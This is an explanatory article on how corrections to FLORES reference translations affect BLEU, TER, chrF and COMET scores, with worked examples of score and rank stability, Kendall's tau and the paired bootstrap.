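# Do BLEU, TER and COMET stay reliable when reference translations are revised?

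## Reference translations, automatic metrics and why references get revised

Automatic metrics score the quality of machine translations. Most of them, including BLEU, TER and COMET, compare the machine's output with a reference, which is a human translation of the same text. Researchers rely on these scores to choose between systems and to report progress from year to year.

The comparison only makes sense if the reference is right, and sometimes it is wrong, especially in languages with few professional translators and no settled spelling. Since 2024, native speakers have been correcting the references of FLORES, a benchmark of the same English sentences translated into more than 200 languages. Each correction changes the reference after people have already published scores against it, so anyone comparing an old score with a new one has to work out how much of the difference comes from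 the systems and how much from the reference.

### How a translation gets its score

An evaluation involves three texts. The source is the sentence to translate, for instance a line from an English news article. The system output, usually called the hypothesis in formulas, is the system's translation of the source. The reference is a human translation of the same source. A metric calculates a number for the sentence, called the segment score, from the output and the reference, and some metrics also use the source.

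A system score covers a whole test set. Some metrics average the scores of individual sentences, while BLEU normally pools its counts over all sentences and computes one score from the totals. Correcting a single reference can change a sentence's score a lot but barely affects the system score. For example, if a correction raises one sentence's score by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average over a test set of 1,012 sentences rises by about 0.01. A revision noticeably changes a system score only if it affects many sentences and moves their scores mostly in the same direction.

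Researchers rely on people to judge whether a translation is good. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each error in an output and grade its severity, and weights then turn the marks into a score. A widely used weighting counts a minor error as one point and a major one as five. WMT (2026), the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, also accepts ratings from other protocols, such as direct assessment, in which a rater gives the whole sentence a single score. Researchers treat MQM as the standard and judge an automatic metric by how closely its scores follow the annotators'.

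That standard is limited by how often human raters disagree. *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024) puts agreement in large evaluations at potentially around 0.5 kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Ratings are also expensive, so most languages have none. WMT points to collections such as AfriMTE, which covers 13 translation directions involving African languages, and Met-BOUQuET, which covers 159. The 101-language version of FLORES allows 10,100 directions, and for most of them nobody has checked whether any metric agrees with human readers.

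Automatic metrics fall into three families. Overlap metrics count what the output and the reference have in common. BLEU, scored from 0 to 100, starts from the share of one- to four-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. chrF compares sequences of characters instead, and chrF++ adds one- and two-word sequences. Because some languages, such as Burmese and Khmer, do not put spaces between words, Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, proposed spBLEU, which computes BLEU on word pieces produced by the same splitter for every language. They also cite a count covering a decade of machine translation papers, in which 99% reported BLEU and 74% reported no other metric, so references that distort BLEU can affect most published results.

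Edit-distance metrics count the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. TER (translation edit rate) divides that count by the length of the reference, so a lower score is better.

Learned metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings of earlier translations. COMET takes the source text, the machine translation and the reference, and predicts a rating. Unlike a count of shared words, it can give credit for a synonym, but its training ratings cover only some languages.

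Quality estimation predicts quality from the source and the output alone, so revising a reference does not change its scores. Researchers can also use it to score human translations. Dale, Burchell and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task*, describe a French team that ran the quality estimation model MetricX-24 on its own post-edited translations and got lower predicted error rates than for any of the machine translations. French is an easy case, though, and the organisers of the 2026 task acknowledge that they do not know how well such methods work for languages outside the training data.

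### How FLORES was made

FLORES began in 2019 with two languages, Nepali and Sinhala, each paired with English. Guzmán, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The FLoRes Evaluation Datasets for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, had three raters score each translation from 0 to 100 and removed translations that averaged below 70.

Its successor, FLORES-101, put the same 3,001 sentences into 101 languages so that researchers could test translation between any two of them. Meta AI announced it in *The FLORES-101 data set* on 4 June 2021. Dropping a bad sentence was harder than before, because a sentence missing in one language would have left a gap in every pairing with that language. The sentences were all originally in English and came in equal thirds from Wikinews, Wikijunior (nonfiction for children) and the travel guide Wikivoyage. Goyal and colleagues divided them into a dev set of 997 sentences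 for tuning systems, a devtest set of 1,012 for testing during development, and a test set of 992 kept hidden behind an evaluation server.

Professional translators did the work and were not allowed to use machine translation. They had to be native speakers with at least two years' experience. Colleagues edited the translations and software checked them, then a second company reviewed 20% of the sentences, the same ones in every language. Its reviewers logged errors in nine categories, from punctuation to mistranslation, and graded each as minor, major or critical. These errors determined a quality score from 0 to 100, and if a language scored below 90, its translations went back to the first company with the reviewers' report. This happened to 45 of the 101 languages, and to some of them three times.

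The later corrections were unsurprising, because a language's translations could pass with a score of 90 and still contain serious mistakes. In the languages that passed, Goyal and colleagues found major or critical errors in an average of 15% of the reviewed sentences, or about 90 of 600, and critical errors in 2%. If the unreviewed sentences were no better, the average devtest set was released with about 150 seriously flawed references.

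FLORES-200 followed in 2022 as part of Meta's translation project No Language Left Behind and brought the total to 204 languages. *No Language Left Behind* (NLLB Team, 2022) describes a new phase before translation, in which translators and reviewers agreed on script, spelling and the treatment of borrowed and newly coined words. All translators of a language then translated the same 200 sentences as a trial, and reviewers commented on these translations before the full job began. The final check again used a 20% sample and a threshold of 90. Ten languages needed retranslation, which the paper compares with 45 in FLORES-101. Those ten come from the 73 languages that went through the new workflow, so the retranslation rate fell from 45% to about 14%, which is still a large improvement.

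The check was not equally strict everywhere. For some Arabic varieties, translators adapted the Modern Standard Arabic text, and reviewers then read a 10% sample and a list of terms, or only the list for the varieties closest to Modern Standard Arabic. The threshold is also explained in different ways. For FLORES-200, Costa-jussà and colleagues explain a score of 90 as independent raters agreeing with 90% of the reference translations. Goyal and colleagues calculate the score from the number of errors, so a set could pass with serious errors in more than a tenth of its sample.

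Mistranslation and unnatural wording remained the most common faults in FLORES-200. The NLLB Team attributed them mainly to translators borrowing words and grammar from other languages prominent in their communities, and to many people seldom using the target language for formal, informative prose. Reviewers also found inconsistent spelling increasingly often, because several of the new languages have no firm spelling standard.

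### Corrections under the Open Language Data Initiative

The Open Language Data Initiative (OLDI), a volunteer community of researchers, now maintains the benchmark under the name FLORES+. Burchell, Maillard and colleagues (2024) chose this name in *Findings of the WMT 2024 Shared Task* to distinguish the changing version from the fixed older ones. FLORES+ contains the 997 dev and 1,012 devtest sentences but not the hidden test set. OLDI records changes in a changelog, and anyone who compares two published scores needs to know which release each is based on.

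OLDI's *Contribution Guidelines* cover both fixes to existing data and new translations. Someone who wants to correct the data for a language first writes to the organisers, so that two teams do not do the same work. The contributor then looks up the code for the language, its script and its exact variety, fills in a dataset card that describes who did the work and how, and makes sure that every translator has accepted the translation rules. The new text and the card go to Hugging Face, which hosts the data, as a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers can accept or refuse.

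Many contributors also enter OLDI's yearly shared task at WMT and write a short paper about their data. In the 2024 round, one team corrected Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and isiZulu, and another corrected Asturian. The 2025 round covered Norwegian Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian, and Standard Moroccan Tamazight, a Berber language. OLDI strongly encourages a check by a second native speaker and lets contributors choose their validation experiments. Its rules have no equivalent of the 20% sample and the threshold of 90, so confidence in a corrected reference depends on who corrected it. OLDI's *Dataset card for Norwegian Bokmål (moderate variety)* names two native writers who are highly proficient in English and have professional translation experience.

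OLDI's *Translation guidelines* forbid FLORES+ translators to use or even consult machine translation. This includes post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's draft. Dale and colleagues say the rule keeps "machine bias" out of an evaluation set. A reference made from one system's output retains much of that system's vocabulary and word order, even after careful editing. That system then scores well because its output resembles the reference, while a system with different but equally good wording scores worse. OLDI allows post-editing in its training data, which isn't used to compare systems.

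According to Burchell and colleagues, the team that corrected the Hausa text found evidence that the original was based on Google Translate output, although FLORES-101 had already prohibited this. The organisers have also made exceptions to the ban on machine translation. In 2024 they accepted post-edited texts in Aragonese, Aranese, Asturian and Valencian because another shared task depended on them, and flagged this in the metadata. In the 2026 call, they describe machine translation as "generally forbidden" and ask anyone who wants an exception to discuss it beforehand.

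### What a revision changes

A revised reference is a reference translation changed after publication. There are three common reasons for such changes, and how to interpret a difference in scores depends on the reason.

One reason to revise a reference is to correct an error. If a Norwegian translator rendered iron, the metal, with the word for a clothes iron, a system that translated the word correctly would lose credit for it. After the correction, that system's score should rise, and the score of a system that made the same mistake as the translator should fall.

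A revision may also apply a norm of spelling or vocabulary. Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, objected to the Xitsonga text because it used "dokodela", a borrowed word for doctor, instead of "Dr". The old word did not mislead anyone about the meaning, so whether a system deserves to lose points for it depends on whose norm counts, and speakers can differ on that. The Norwegian correctors kept to conservative forms so that their text would remain distinct from a separate version in Radical Bokmål, which is also within the official norms. When norms differ enough, contributors add a new reference and keep the old one. *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation* (2026) does this for Mozambican varieties whose close relatives, Tsonga and Chichewa, were already in FLORES+.

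Finally, someone may reword a sentence that was already correct. Suppose a reference reads "The storm closed the airport for two days", and a reviser prefers "The airport was shut for two days because of the storm". Both are sound. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026), which builds on the Greek part of FLORES+, treats the references as good translations but not necessarily the only ones. If a system's score changes after a rewording like this, the quality of its translations has not changed.

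Corrections mix these reasons, often within one sentence. The Tamazight revisers changed 36% of the FLORES sentences, citing faults including misspellings, unnecessary loanwords and mistranslations. The Norwegian team set out to correct only unambiguous mistakes, which should keep free rewording to a minimum, though an over-literal sentence is hard to repair without rephrasing it.

### Reference side and source side

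FLORES can be used to test translation in either direction. The Hausa file supplies the references for English-to-Hausa translation and the source sentences for Hausa-to-English translation, so correcting it revises the references only for translation into Hausa. In that direction, a researcher can score the same system outputs against both the old and the new references.

For Hausa to English, the references are the unchanged English originals, but the Hausa input has been revised. The system may translate the revised sentences differently, so the researcher has to run it again. If the score then rises, the likely explanation is that the input was cleaner, and the result is not evidence of how a metric behaves when references are revised. COMET and quality estimation take the source as an input, so their scores can change even when the system's output stays the same. BLEU and TER do not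 use the source.

Every source text other than the English is a translation and may contain translationese, wording that keeps traces of the original language. Goyal and colleagues conjectured that this hardly matters for low-resource languages, because systems for those languages still made so many severe mistakes. This argument weakens as systems improve. Corrections that remove over-literal phrasing also change how much translationese the source texts contain.

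In a benchmark of 204 languages, the corrected text of one language serves as the reference in 203 translation directions and as the source in another 203. Papers on multilingual systems often report a single average over many directions, which after a correction combines the effect of new references with the effect of new inputs.

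## Three things "reliable" can mean when the reference changes

Suppose a researcher scores several systems' translations into Hausa, then scores the same translations again after native speakers correct the reference. The scores change. Whether this makes the metric unreliable depends on what the researcher wanted from it.

Comparing a score from 2023 with one from 2026 requires score stability, which means that the metric gives the same outputs the same score under both references. Choosing between systems requires rank stability, which means that the metric puts the systems in the same order under both references, even if the scores change. Knowing whether a higher score means a better translation requires human agreement, which means that the metric's scores match human ratings of the outputs at least as closely under the new reference as under the old one. Human agreement is usually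 measured by a correlation or by the share of system pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order.

Human agreement also depends on whose ratings the researcher uses. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared metrics with both the original ratings and new MQM annotations of the same WMT translations, and the ranking of the metrics changed completely.

A metric can lack score stability and still have the other two properties. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, scored 16 English-to-German entries from WMT 2020 with COMET, first against the official reference and then against a human paraphrase of it. Most scores fell by about 0.2, a large drop when the best machine system started at 0.58. But only two neighbouring systems swapped places in the ranking, and with either reference COMET ordered 92.4% of system pairs as the human raters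 did.

### The common part and the specific part of a score change

An invented example shows why the order can stay the same despite such a large drop. Suppose systems A, B and C score 40, 38 and 30 against the old reference, on a metric that runs from 0 to 100, and the reference is then revised in one of two ways. A spelling revision restores standard spellings that all three systems already use. A vocabulary revision replaces borrowed words with native ones, which B uses more often than A and C do.

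| System | Old reference | After the spelling revision | After the vocabulary revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 44 (+4) | 44 (+4) |
| B | 38 | 43 (+5) | 45 (+7) |
| C | 30 | 36 (+6) | 34 (+4) |

Both revisions raise the average score by 5 points. This average is the common part of the change. Each system's specific part is its own change minus the common part:

change in a system's score = common part + specific part

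After the spelling revision, the specific parts are −1 for A, 0 for B and +1 for C. After the vocabulary revision, they are −1 for A, +2 for B and −1 for C.

The common part cancels out when we compare two systems. If A leads B by some gap under the old reference, then A's lead under the new reference is

new lead = old lead + (A's specific part − B's specific part)

So B overtakes A only if B's specific part is larger than A's by more than the old lead. A led by 2 points. The spelling revision favours B by 1 point, which leaves A ahead by 1. The vocabulary revision favours B by 3 points, which puts B in first place. If it had favoured A by 3 points, A's lead would have grown to 5 and the order would have stayed the same. The common part doesn't affect the order, even if it is 50 points instead of 5.

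The common part is an average, so it depends on which systems the researcher included. When two systems are close, it is better to report the difference between their specific parts, which does not depend on the other systems included.

Specific parts can also differ between systems without changing their order. If a revision cuts every score by a tenth, A falls by 4 points and C by only 3, but C cannot overtake A this way, because A's extra loss is always a tenth of the gap between them.

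The same arithmetic applies to any benchmark with reference answers. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a correction that changed 27 reference answers in a tax benchmark of 300 cases. When the researchers rescored the stored responses of three language models, all three scores rose. The gap between two of the models, Haiku and Gemma, shrank from 14 cases to four because the trailing model gained ten more cases than the leader. Their order stayed the same, but if the original gap had been nine cases, the same correction would have reversed it.

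### Kendall's tau

With three systems, anyone can see whether the order has changed. For longer lists, researchers usually report Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same items pair by pair. A pair is concordant if both rankings put it in the same order and discordant if they disagree. With no ties,

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

where *n* systems make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1. Every swapped pair lowers tau by 2 divided by the number of pairs.

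Our three systems make three pairs: A–B, A–C and B–C. The spelling revision keeps the order within all three, so tau is 3/3 = 1. The vocabulary revision reverses A–B and keeps the other two, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. This large drop comes from a single swap between two systems that were 2 points apart. The 16 entries that Zouhar and colleagues ranked make 120 pairs, so a single swap gives a tau of 0.983.

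Tau gives a swap between near-equals the same weight as a swap between the best and the worst system, and it is almost always high when the systems differ widely in quality. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, make the second point about correlations with human ratings, where any metric that can tell the strongest entries from the weakest will already do well. The same problem arises when one metric produces both rankings. With a tau of 0.95 among 20 systems of very mixed quality, there may still be several swaps among the top systems, which are the ones people choose between. It helps to report the number of swapped pairs and the gap between the systems in each pair as well.

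Search engine researchers have studied this question for longer. To test a search engine, assessors mark which documents are relevant to a query, and they often disagree. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, ranked the same retrieval systems with different sets of judgments and found that the rankings correlated very highly. TREC, the series of evaluation workshops that built the test collections, reports a mean tau of 0.938. This is encouraging for translation, but only by analogy. Differences between assessors may partly average out over many queries, whereas corrections to a reference can all go in the same direction, for example when the same loanword is replaced everywhere.

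### Significance and the paired bootstrap

Even with a fixed reference, a small lead may be an accident of which sentences are in the test set. The standard check is the paired bootstrap, which Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, set out for BLEU. For a test set of 300 sentences it works as follows:

1. Draw 300 sentences at random from the set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
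2. Score both systems on this new set and note which one wins.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
4. If one system wins at least 95% of the time, call its lead significant at the 95% level.

The method is called paired because every draw scores both systems on the same sentences. Koehn tried it on two systems that were 2 BLEU points apart on 30,000 sentences and split those sentences into 100 sets of 300. The better system's lead was significant in 65 of the sets, so with 300 sentences the test missed a real difference of 2 points about a third of the time.

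The bootstrap resamples sentences but keeps the reference fixed. If a reference misspells a common word throughout, the misspelling lowers the same systems' scores in nearly every draw, and the resulting gap comes out as significant. In the invented example, A's lead could be significant under the old reference and B's lead significant under the new one. Both results would be calculated correctly, because each test accounts only for variation in which sentences are sampled.

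A researcher who has both references can instead resample the change in the score gap between two systems. For each draw, they score both systems against both references and calculate how much the gap changes. If the change has the same sign in at least 95% of draws, the revision probably favours one system in general and not only on a few sentences.

Statistical significance doesn't measure how large a difference is. Zouhar and colleagues point out that a large enough test set can make almost any difference significant, including one no reader would notice.

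### "The scores moved, so the metric is unreliable"

When scores change after a correction, it is tempting to blame the metric. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The system outputs are the same as before, so their quality is the same.
2. The metric gives them a different score after the correction.
3. A valid metric would not move when quality has not changed.
4. So the metric is unreliable.

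The conclusion depends on step 3, which is easy to leave unstated. Step 3 would be true of a judge who reads both languages perfectly, because such a judge doesn't need the reference. BLEU does need it, because it has no other evidence of what a good translation looks like. In the clothes-iron example, the old score of the system that got the word right was too low, so it has to change to become right. A metric that ignored the corrected reference would be worse, not more reliable. Taken literally, step 3 would also favour a useless metric that gives every translation a score of 50.

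Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, build the same objection into their experiments. They deliberately damage good references and expect a sound metric to score the same output lower against the damaged version. Their fixed baseline is a set of quality estimation metrics, whose scores cannot change because they ignore the reference. Kim and colleagues say explicitly that these metrics are not an ideal to match, since a metric that uses the reference ought to do better.

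A COMET score that barely changes when a reference error is corrected can also have a good explanation. Because COMET takes the source as input as well as the reference, it could in principle detect the error and discount it. But it may instead have detected neither the error nor its correction, and the score alone can't distinguish these cases.

How well step 3 holds depends on why someone revised the reference. It holds if they only reworded a sound sentence. If they fixed a mistranslation, it fails for any metric that depends on the reference. Changes in spelling conventions fall in between.

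A good reply to this objection is that people don't use scores as carefully as the objection requires. They treat a score as a level ("this system gets 40 on FLORES") and compare levels from different papers. If one paper reported 40 for system A before the spelling revision, and a later paper reports 43 for a new system D against the revised reference, D seems 3 points better. But A would score 44 against the revised reference, so D is a point behind.

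Koehn warned that a BLEU score for one system on one test set is "not very meaningful by itself". COMET has the same problem for additional reasons. Zouhar and colleagues scored one system's English-to-German output and got 0.796 with an outdated version of the COMET software and 0.837 with the current one. They also found that at least 12% of the papers they checked did not say which COMET model they had used. A difference between two published scores may therefore come from the software, the model or the reference, and the reader may be unable to tell which.

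The reply is right about how a changed score affects comparisons across papers, but it doesn't support the conclusion about the metric, because nothing in the example suggests that the metric prefers the wrong system. Rescoring system A's output against the new reference would fix the comparison, but only if someone kept that output. Without it, the other systems' score changes give an estimate of the change common to all systems, but not of the change specific to A, which is what matters when A and D are close.

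### What each study design can show

One of the two ways researchers have studied revised references is an old-against-new comparison, which scores the original reference as if it were system output against the corrected reference. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* does this with BLEU, TER and COMET, using only the sentences that the revisers changed. The scores measure how much the revisers changed those sentences. A BLEU score of 90 would mean that they changed little, and a score of 50 that they rewrote a lot. Because the comparison includes no machine translations, it cannot show how much any system's score changed or whether two systems swapped ranks.

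The number of edits between the old and new references limits how much a system's edit count can change and how far apart two systems can be and still swap places. An output can be turned into the new reference by first turning it into the old one and then making the revisers' changes, so its new edit count is at most its old count plus the number of edits between the references. The same reasoning works in the other direction. If a revision made 700 word edits in a test set of 25,000 words, no system's count can move by more than 700, or 2.8 edits per 100 words. Two systems can swap places only if they were less than twice that, 5.6 edits per 100 words, apart. The limit is exact for inserted, deleted and substituted words. TER also allows phrases to move, and its software searches for these moves approximately, so for TER the limit is a guide. COMET has no comparable guarantee.

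The limit is often too loose to be conclusive, because the leading systems' scores tend to differ by less than that. The African-language figures cover only corrected sentences, so they have to be scaled down before they apply to a whole test set. If revisers changed 7% of the sentences, the other 93% contribute no change.

A researcher can answer the question directly by scoring stored outputs from several systems against both the original and revised references. One system's two scores are enough to test score stability, and scores from several systems allow a test of rank stability. The rank test is more demanding when the systems' scores are close, because small differences in how much the revision changes each score can then reverse the order.

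Öktem, Farhi and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Tamazight Portions of FLORES+ and OLDI Seed Datasets*, used both designs. They compared the old and new texts, then scored eleven system settings against each. For translation into Tamazight, every setting scored slightly better against the corrected references on BLEU, chrF++ and TER. The researchers take these gains as confirmation that noise in the old references had measurably affected "evaluation quality". But the gains show only that the corrected wording is a little closer to what the systems produce. Evaluation improved only if the new scores track translation quality more closely, and the study can't show this because nobody rated the translations.

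The vocabulary revision, which moved B above A, shows why neither design can fill this gap. If human raters rank A first, B second and C last, the metric agreed with them on all three pairs before the revision and on two afterwards, so the revision did harm. If they rank B first, A second and C last, agreement rose from two pairs to three. The metric's scores are the same in both cases, and only the human ratings differ.

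The one partial exception is a revision that doesn't change how the metric ranks the systems, because the metric then agrees with any human ranking of those systems as well as it did before. That agreement may have been poor, though, and agreement on individual sentences can still have changed.

A better translation does not always make a better reference. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024) found that the worst of four human translations also made the worst reference. But the paraphrased references that Freitag and colleagues collected brought BLEU's ranking of systems closer to the human one, even though they got slightly lower accuracy ratings than the translations they came from and gave much lower BLEU scores.

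## How a revised reference moves BLEU, chrF and TER

BLEU, chrF and TER compare strings of words or characters without considering meaning. A reader can calculate all three by hand for a single sentence and see exactly how one correction to the reference changes each score.

### One corrected word in BLEU

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 because human evaluation was slow and expensive. In the usual form of the formula, which *TensorBLEU* (2025) sets out,

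BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ to p₄ are the shares of matching one- to four-word sequences. The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the four shares, which is low if any one of them is low. BLEU also clips the counts, so a sequence earns at most as many matches as it has occurrences in the reference. An output that repeats "the" eight times gets one match if the reference contains "the" once.

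BP, the brevity penalty, stops a system from scoring well by translating only the easy words. It is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is exp(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the output.

Suppose the reference is "she bought the old gray coat last Monday" and a system produces exactly those eight words, so its BLEU score is 100. A reviser then rereads the source and finds a mistake in the reference. The reviser changes the last word if she bought the coat on a Sunday, or the fifth if the coat was blue. In either case, the output keeps the old word.

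| Length of sequence | Sequences in the output | Matches after "Monday" becomes "Sunday" | Matches after "gray" becomes "blue" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 word | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 words | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 words | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 words | 5 | 4 | 1 |

When the last word changes, the product of the shares is 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 0.5. Its fourth root is 0.841, so BLEU falls from 100 to 84.1. When the fifth word changes instead, the product is 7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5 = 0.0625, and BLEU falls to 50.0.

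The day is no less important than the colour, but as the last word it belongs to only one sequence of each length from one to four words, so changing it breaks four sequences. Changing the colour, the fifth word, breaks ten. Most words in a long sentence also belong to ten sequences, but changing one of them lowers the score less. In a 25-word sentence, changing a word in the middle lowers a perfect BLEU score to 89.0.

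### The same correction in TER

Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, defined TER as

TER = 100 × edits / words in the reference

In TER, an edit is the insertion, deletion or substitution of one word, or a shift, which moves a run of adjacent words. A shift counts as one edit however many words it moves and however far. In one example, the reference is a 13-word sentence about a Saudi denial of a newspaper report. The output puts "this week" at the start (one shift), has "the Saudis" for "Saudi Arabia" (two substitutions) and lacks "American" (one insertion). Four edits over 13 words give a TER of 31, although a reader would find little wrong with the translation.

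Changing either word in the coat sentence creates one substitution in eight words, so TER rises from 0 to 12.5 regardless of the word's position.

BLEU also depends heavily on whether a reviser changes neighbouring words or words spread across the sentence, but TER does not. If a 25-word output matched the old reference perfectly and the reviser changes four words, TER is 16 wherever they are. If the four words form one phrase in the middle, many of the broken word sequences overlap and BLEU is 76.1. If they are five words apart, BLEU is 52.0. A spelling reform that changes a common word in several places can therefore lower BLEU more than rewriting a whole phrase.

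### chrF and a one-letter correction

Popović proposed chrF in 2015. It combines a precision, the share of the output's character sequences that occur in the reference, with a recall, the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output:

chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

P and R are averages over sequences of one to six characters, and β = 2 weights recall more than precision. These are the defaults in SacreBLEU, the standard scoring software, which also leaves out spaces when extracting the sequences.

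If the reviser only changes "gray" to "grey" to follow British spelling, the sentence still has 33 letters. Precision and recall are therefore equal, and chrF is the average of the six shares of matching character n-grams, one for each length from 1 to 6.

| Length of sequence | Sequences in the output | Matches after "gray" becomes "grey" | Matches after "gray" becomes "blue" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
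| 1 character | 33 | 32 | 29 |
| 2 characters | 32 | 30 | 27 |
| 3 characters | 31 | 28 | 25 |
| 4 characters | 30 | 26 | 23 |
| 5 characters | 29 | 24 | 21 |
| 6 characters | 28 | 22 | 19 |

Changing "gray" to "grey" gives an average chrF of 88.2, while changing it to "blue" gives 78.3. chrF falls less for the spelling change because most of the short character sequences around the new letter still match. BLEU is 50.0 in both cases because it compares whole words, so "grey" and "blue" are equally different from "gray".

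Still, chrF measures shared letters, which are only a rough guide to shared meaning. If the source said that she bought a boat, correcting "coat" to "boat" also changes one letter.

| Correction to the reference | BLEU | TER | chrF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Monday" to "Sunday" | 84.1 | 12.5 | 85.5 |
| "gray" to "blue" | 50.0 | 12.5 | 78.3 |
| "gray" to "grey" | 50.0 | 12.5 | 88.2 |
| "coat" to "boat" | 59.5 | 12.5 | 88.2 |

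A system that wrongly outputs "coat" loses exactly as much chrF as one that uses the American spelling of a colour. It loses less BLEU, because "coat" is the sixth word, which belongs to one fewer four-word sequence than the fifth, where the spelling differs.

### Errors and legitimate variants

This becomes a practical problem in languages where several spellings are acceptable. Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography*, studied translation from English into the Swiss German dialects of Bern and Zurich. They took machine translations that native speakers had rated 100 out of 100 and paired those with the same meaning but different spellings. Then they edited one translation in each pair to change its meaning.

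In one of their examples, two good translations both mean that six members of staff have been treated for injuries. They have seven words each and differ in the spelling of three: "Sechs" or "Sächs", "si" or "sy", "wäge" or "wäg". The edited version keeps the spelling of the first translation but replaces "behandlet" (treated) with "beschtraft" (punished). If we use the first translation as the reference and leave off the full stop, the scores are:

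| Output | BLEU | TER | chrF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same meaning, three words respelled | 0 | 42.9 | 80.9 |
| "Punished" instead of "treated" | 64.3 | 14.3 | 80.6 |

The translation in which the staff are punished gets much better BLEU and TER scores than the correct one, and nearly the same chrF score. Aepli and colleagues concluded that existing metrics, including neural ones, could not reliably evaluate Swiss German, especially sentence by sentence. A system can therefore lose many points against a revised reference because the reviser spells words differently, and the score alone cannot show that spelling is the reason.

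Spelling causes mismatches more often in some languages than in others. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (Alamr, Altuwaijri and colleagues, 2026) analysed a system that translated English conversations into Arabic dialects. Half of the reference words had an exact match in the output. Another 1.8% differed only in spelling, and 7.9% had the same stem with a different attached particle. The largest group of mismatches, 39.2% of reference words, had a different word in the output. Some of these were synonyms, such as two Mauritanian words for "necessary", and some were presumably errors, but telling them apart would take native speakers.

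They then normalised spelling and word forms in both the outputs and the references. The average spBLEU score rose by 1.59 points, but the change varied by dialect. Mauritanian gained 12.6 points and Yemeni 11.3, while Egyptian lost 7.2 and Moroccan 6.1. The losses may have occurred because spBLEU counts word pieces, and normalisation can remove pieces that used to match or change how the software splits a word.

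### Long words and word division

Spelling corrections to a reference change word-based scores more in languages that put into one word what English spreads over several. The isiZulu sentence "Ngiyakuthanda" means "I love you". If a reviser corrects one letter of it, an output with the old spelling has a TER of 100, compared with 33.3 for a one-letter correction to the English sentence. Over a whole test set, the same number of corrected letters affects a larger share of the words when the words are fewer and longer. chrF is less sensitive to this because it compares character n-grams, whose length does not depend on word length.

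Moving the boundary between words affects BLEU and TER even more. If an output and the old reference both read "she bought the old raincoat there last Monday", and the reviser splits "raincoat" into "rain coat", the new reference has nine words. BLEU loses the same sequences as when "gray" became "blue", and a brevity penalty of 0.88 also applies, so the score falls to 44.1. TER rises to 22.2, from one substitution and one insertion over nine words. chrF stays at 100, because no letter has changed and the default settings ignore spaces. chrF++ would fall, since it also counts words.

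Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, found spelling errors in the South Azerbaijani text of FLORES+. The language uses a Perso-Arabic script, and its spelling often calls for a zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character that keeps two letters from connecting but adds no space between them. The FLORES+ text often had a space there instead, or nothing. A native speaker reviewed the first 50 sentences of the dev set and marked spelling errors in 29 of them.

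| Language | Characters edited (%) | TER, old text against corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asante Twi | 15.5 | 26.0 |
| South Azerbaijani | 16.4 | 63.6 |
| Jinghpaw | 44.6 | 76.2 |

The correctors changed about the same share of characters in Asante Twi and South Azerbaijani, but TER is more than twice as high in South Azerbaijani. In Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, the corrector found mistranslations and omissions throughout, so its high TER reflects much more than spelling. Judged by TER alone, the South Azerbaijani text looks nearly as bad. These figures come from one corrector per language, and South Azerbaijani writers vary in how they handle some letters.

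### Why the score can rise, fall or stay put

As with the clothes iron, a correction makes an output score worse if it has the old word and better if it already had the right one. If the output for the coat sentence had used "blue", its BLEU score would have risen from 50 to 100. If it had used "green", neither BLEU nor TER would have changed, because "green" matched neither reference.

A whole test set mixes these three cases, so the direction of the change depends on whether the revision brings the reference closer to what systems usually produce. Correcting misspellings tends to raise scores because systems learn mostly from text with standard spelling, which may be why the Tamazight scores rose. Removing machine-translated wording tends to lower scores, especially for the system that produced it. The Hausa references that a team traced to Google Translate may be an example.

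The size of the change in score depends on how much the output matched the original reference. Suppose an output contains the old form wherever a revision changes a word, and the revision changes a fraction q of the words at random. A matching sequence of n words then still matches with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Taking the geometric mean over n = 1 to 4 multiplies BLEU by about (1 − q)^2.5. If q is 8%, the factor is 0.81, so a system that scored 50 loses about 9 points, while a system that scored 5 loses less than one. In TER, a word that was already a substitution usually still counts as one substitution after the correction. A weak system's score can therefore stay almost the same after hundreds of corrections, so a stable score doesn't show that the corrections were minor.

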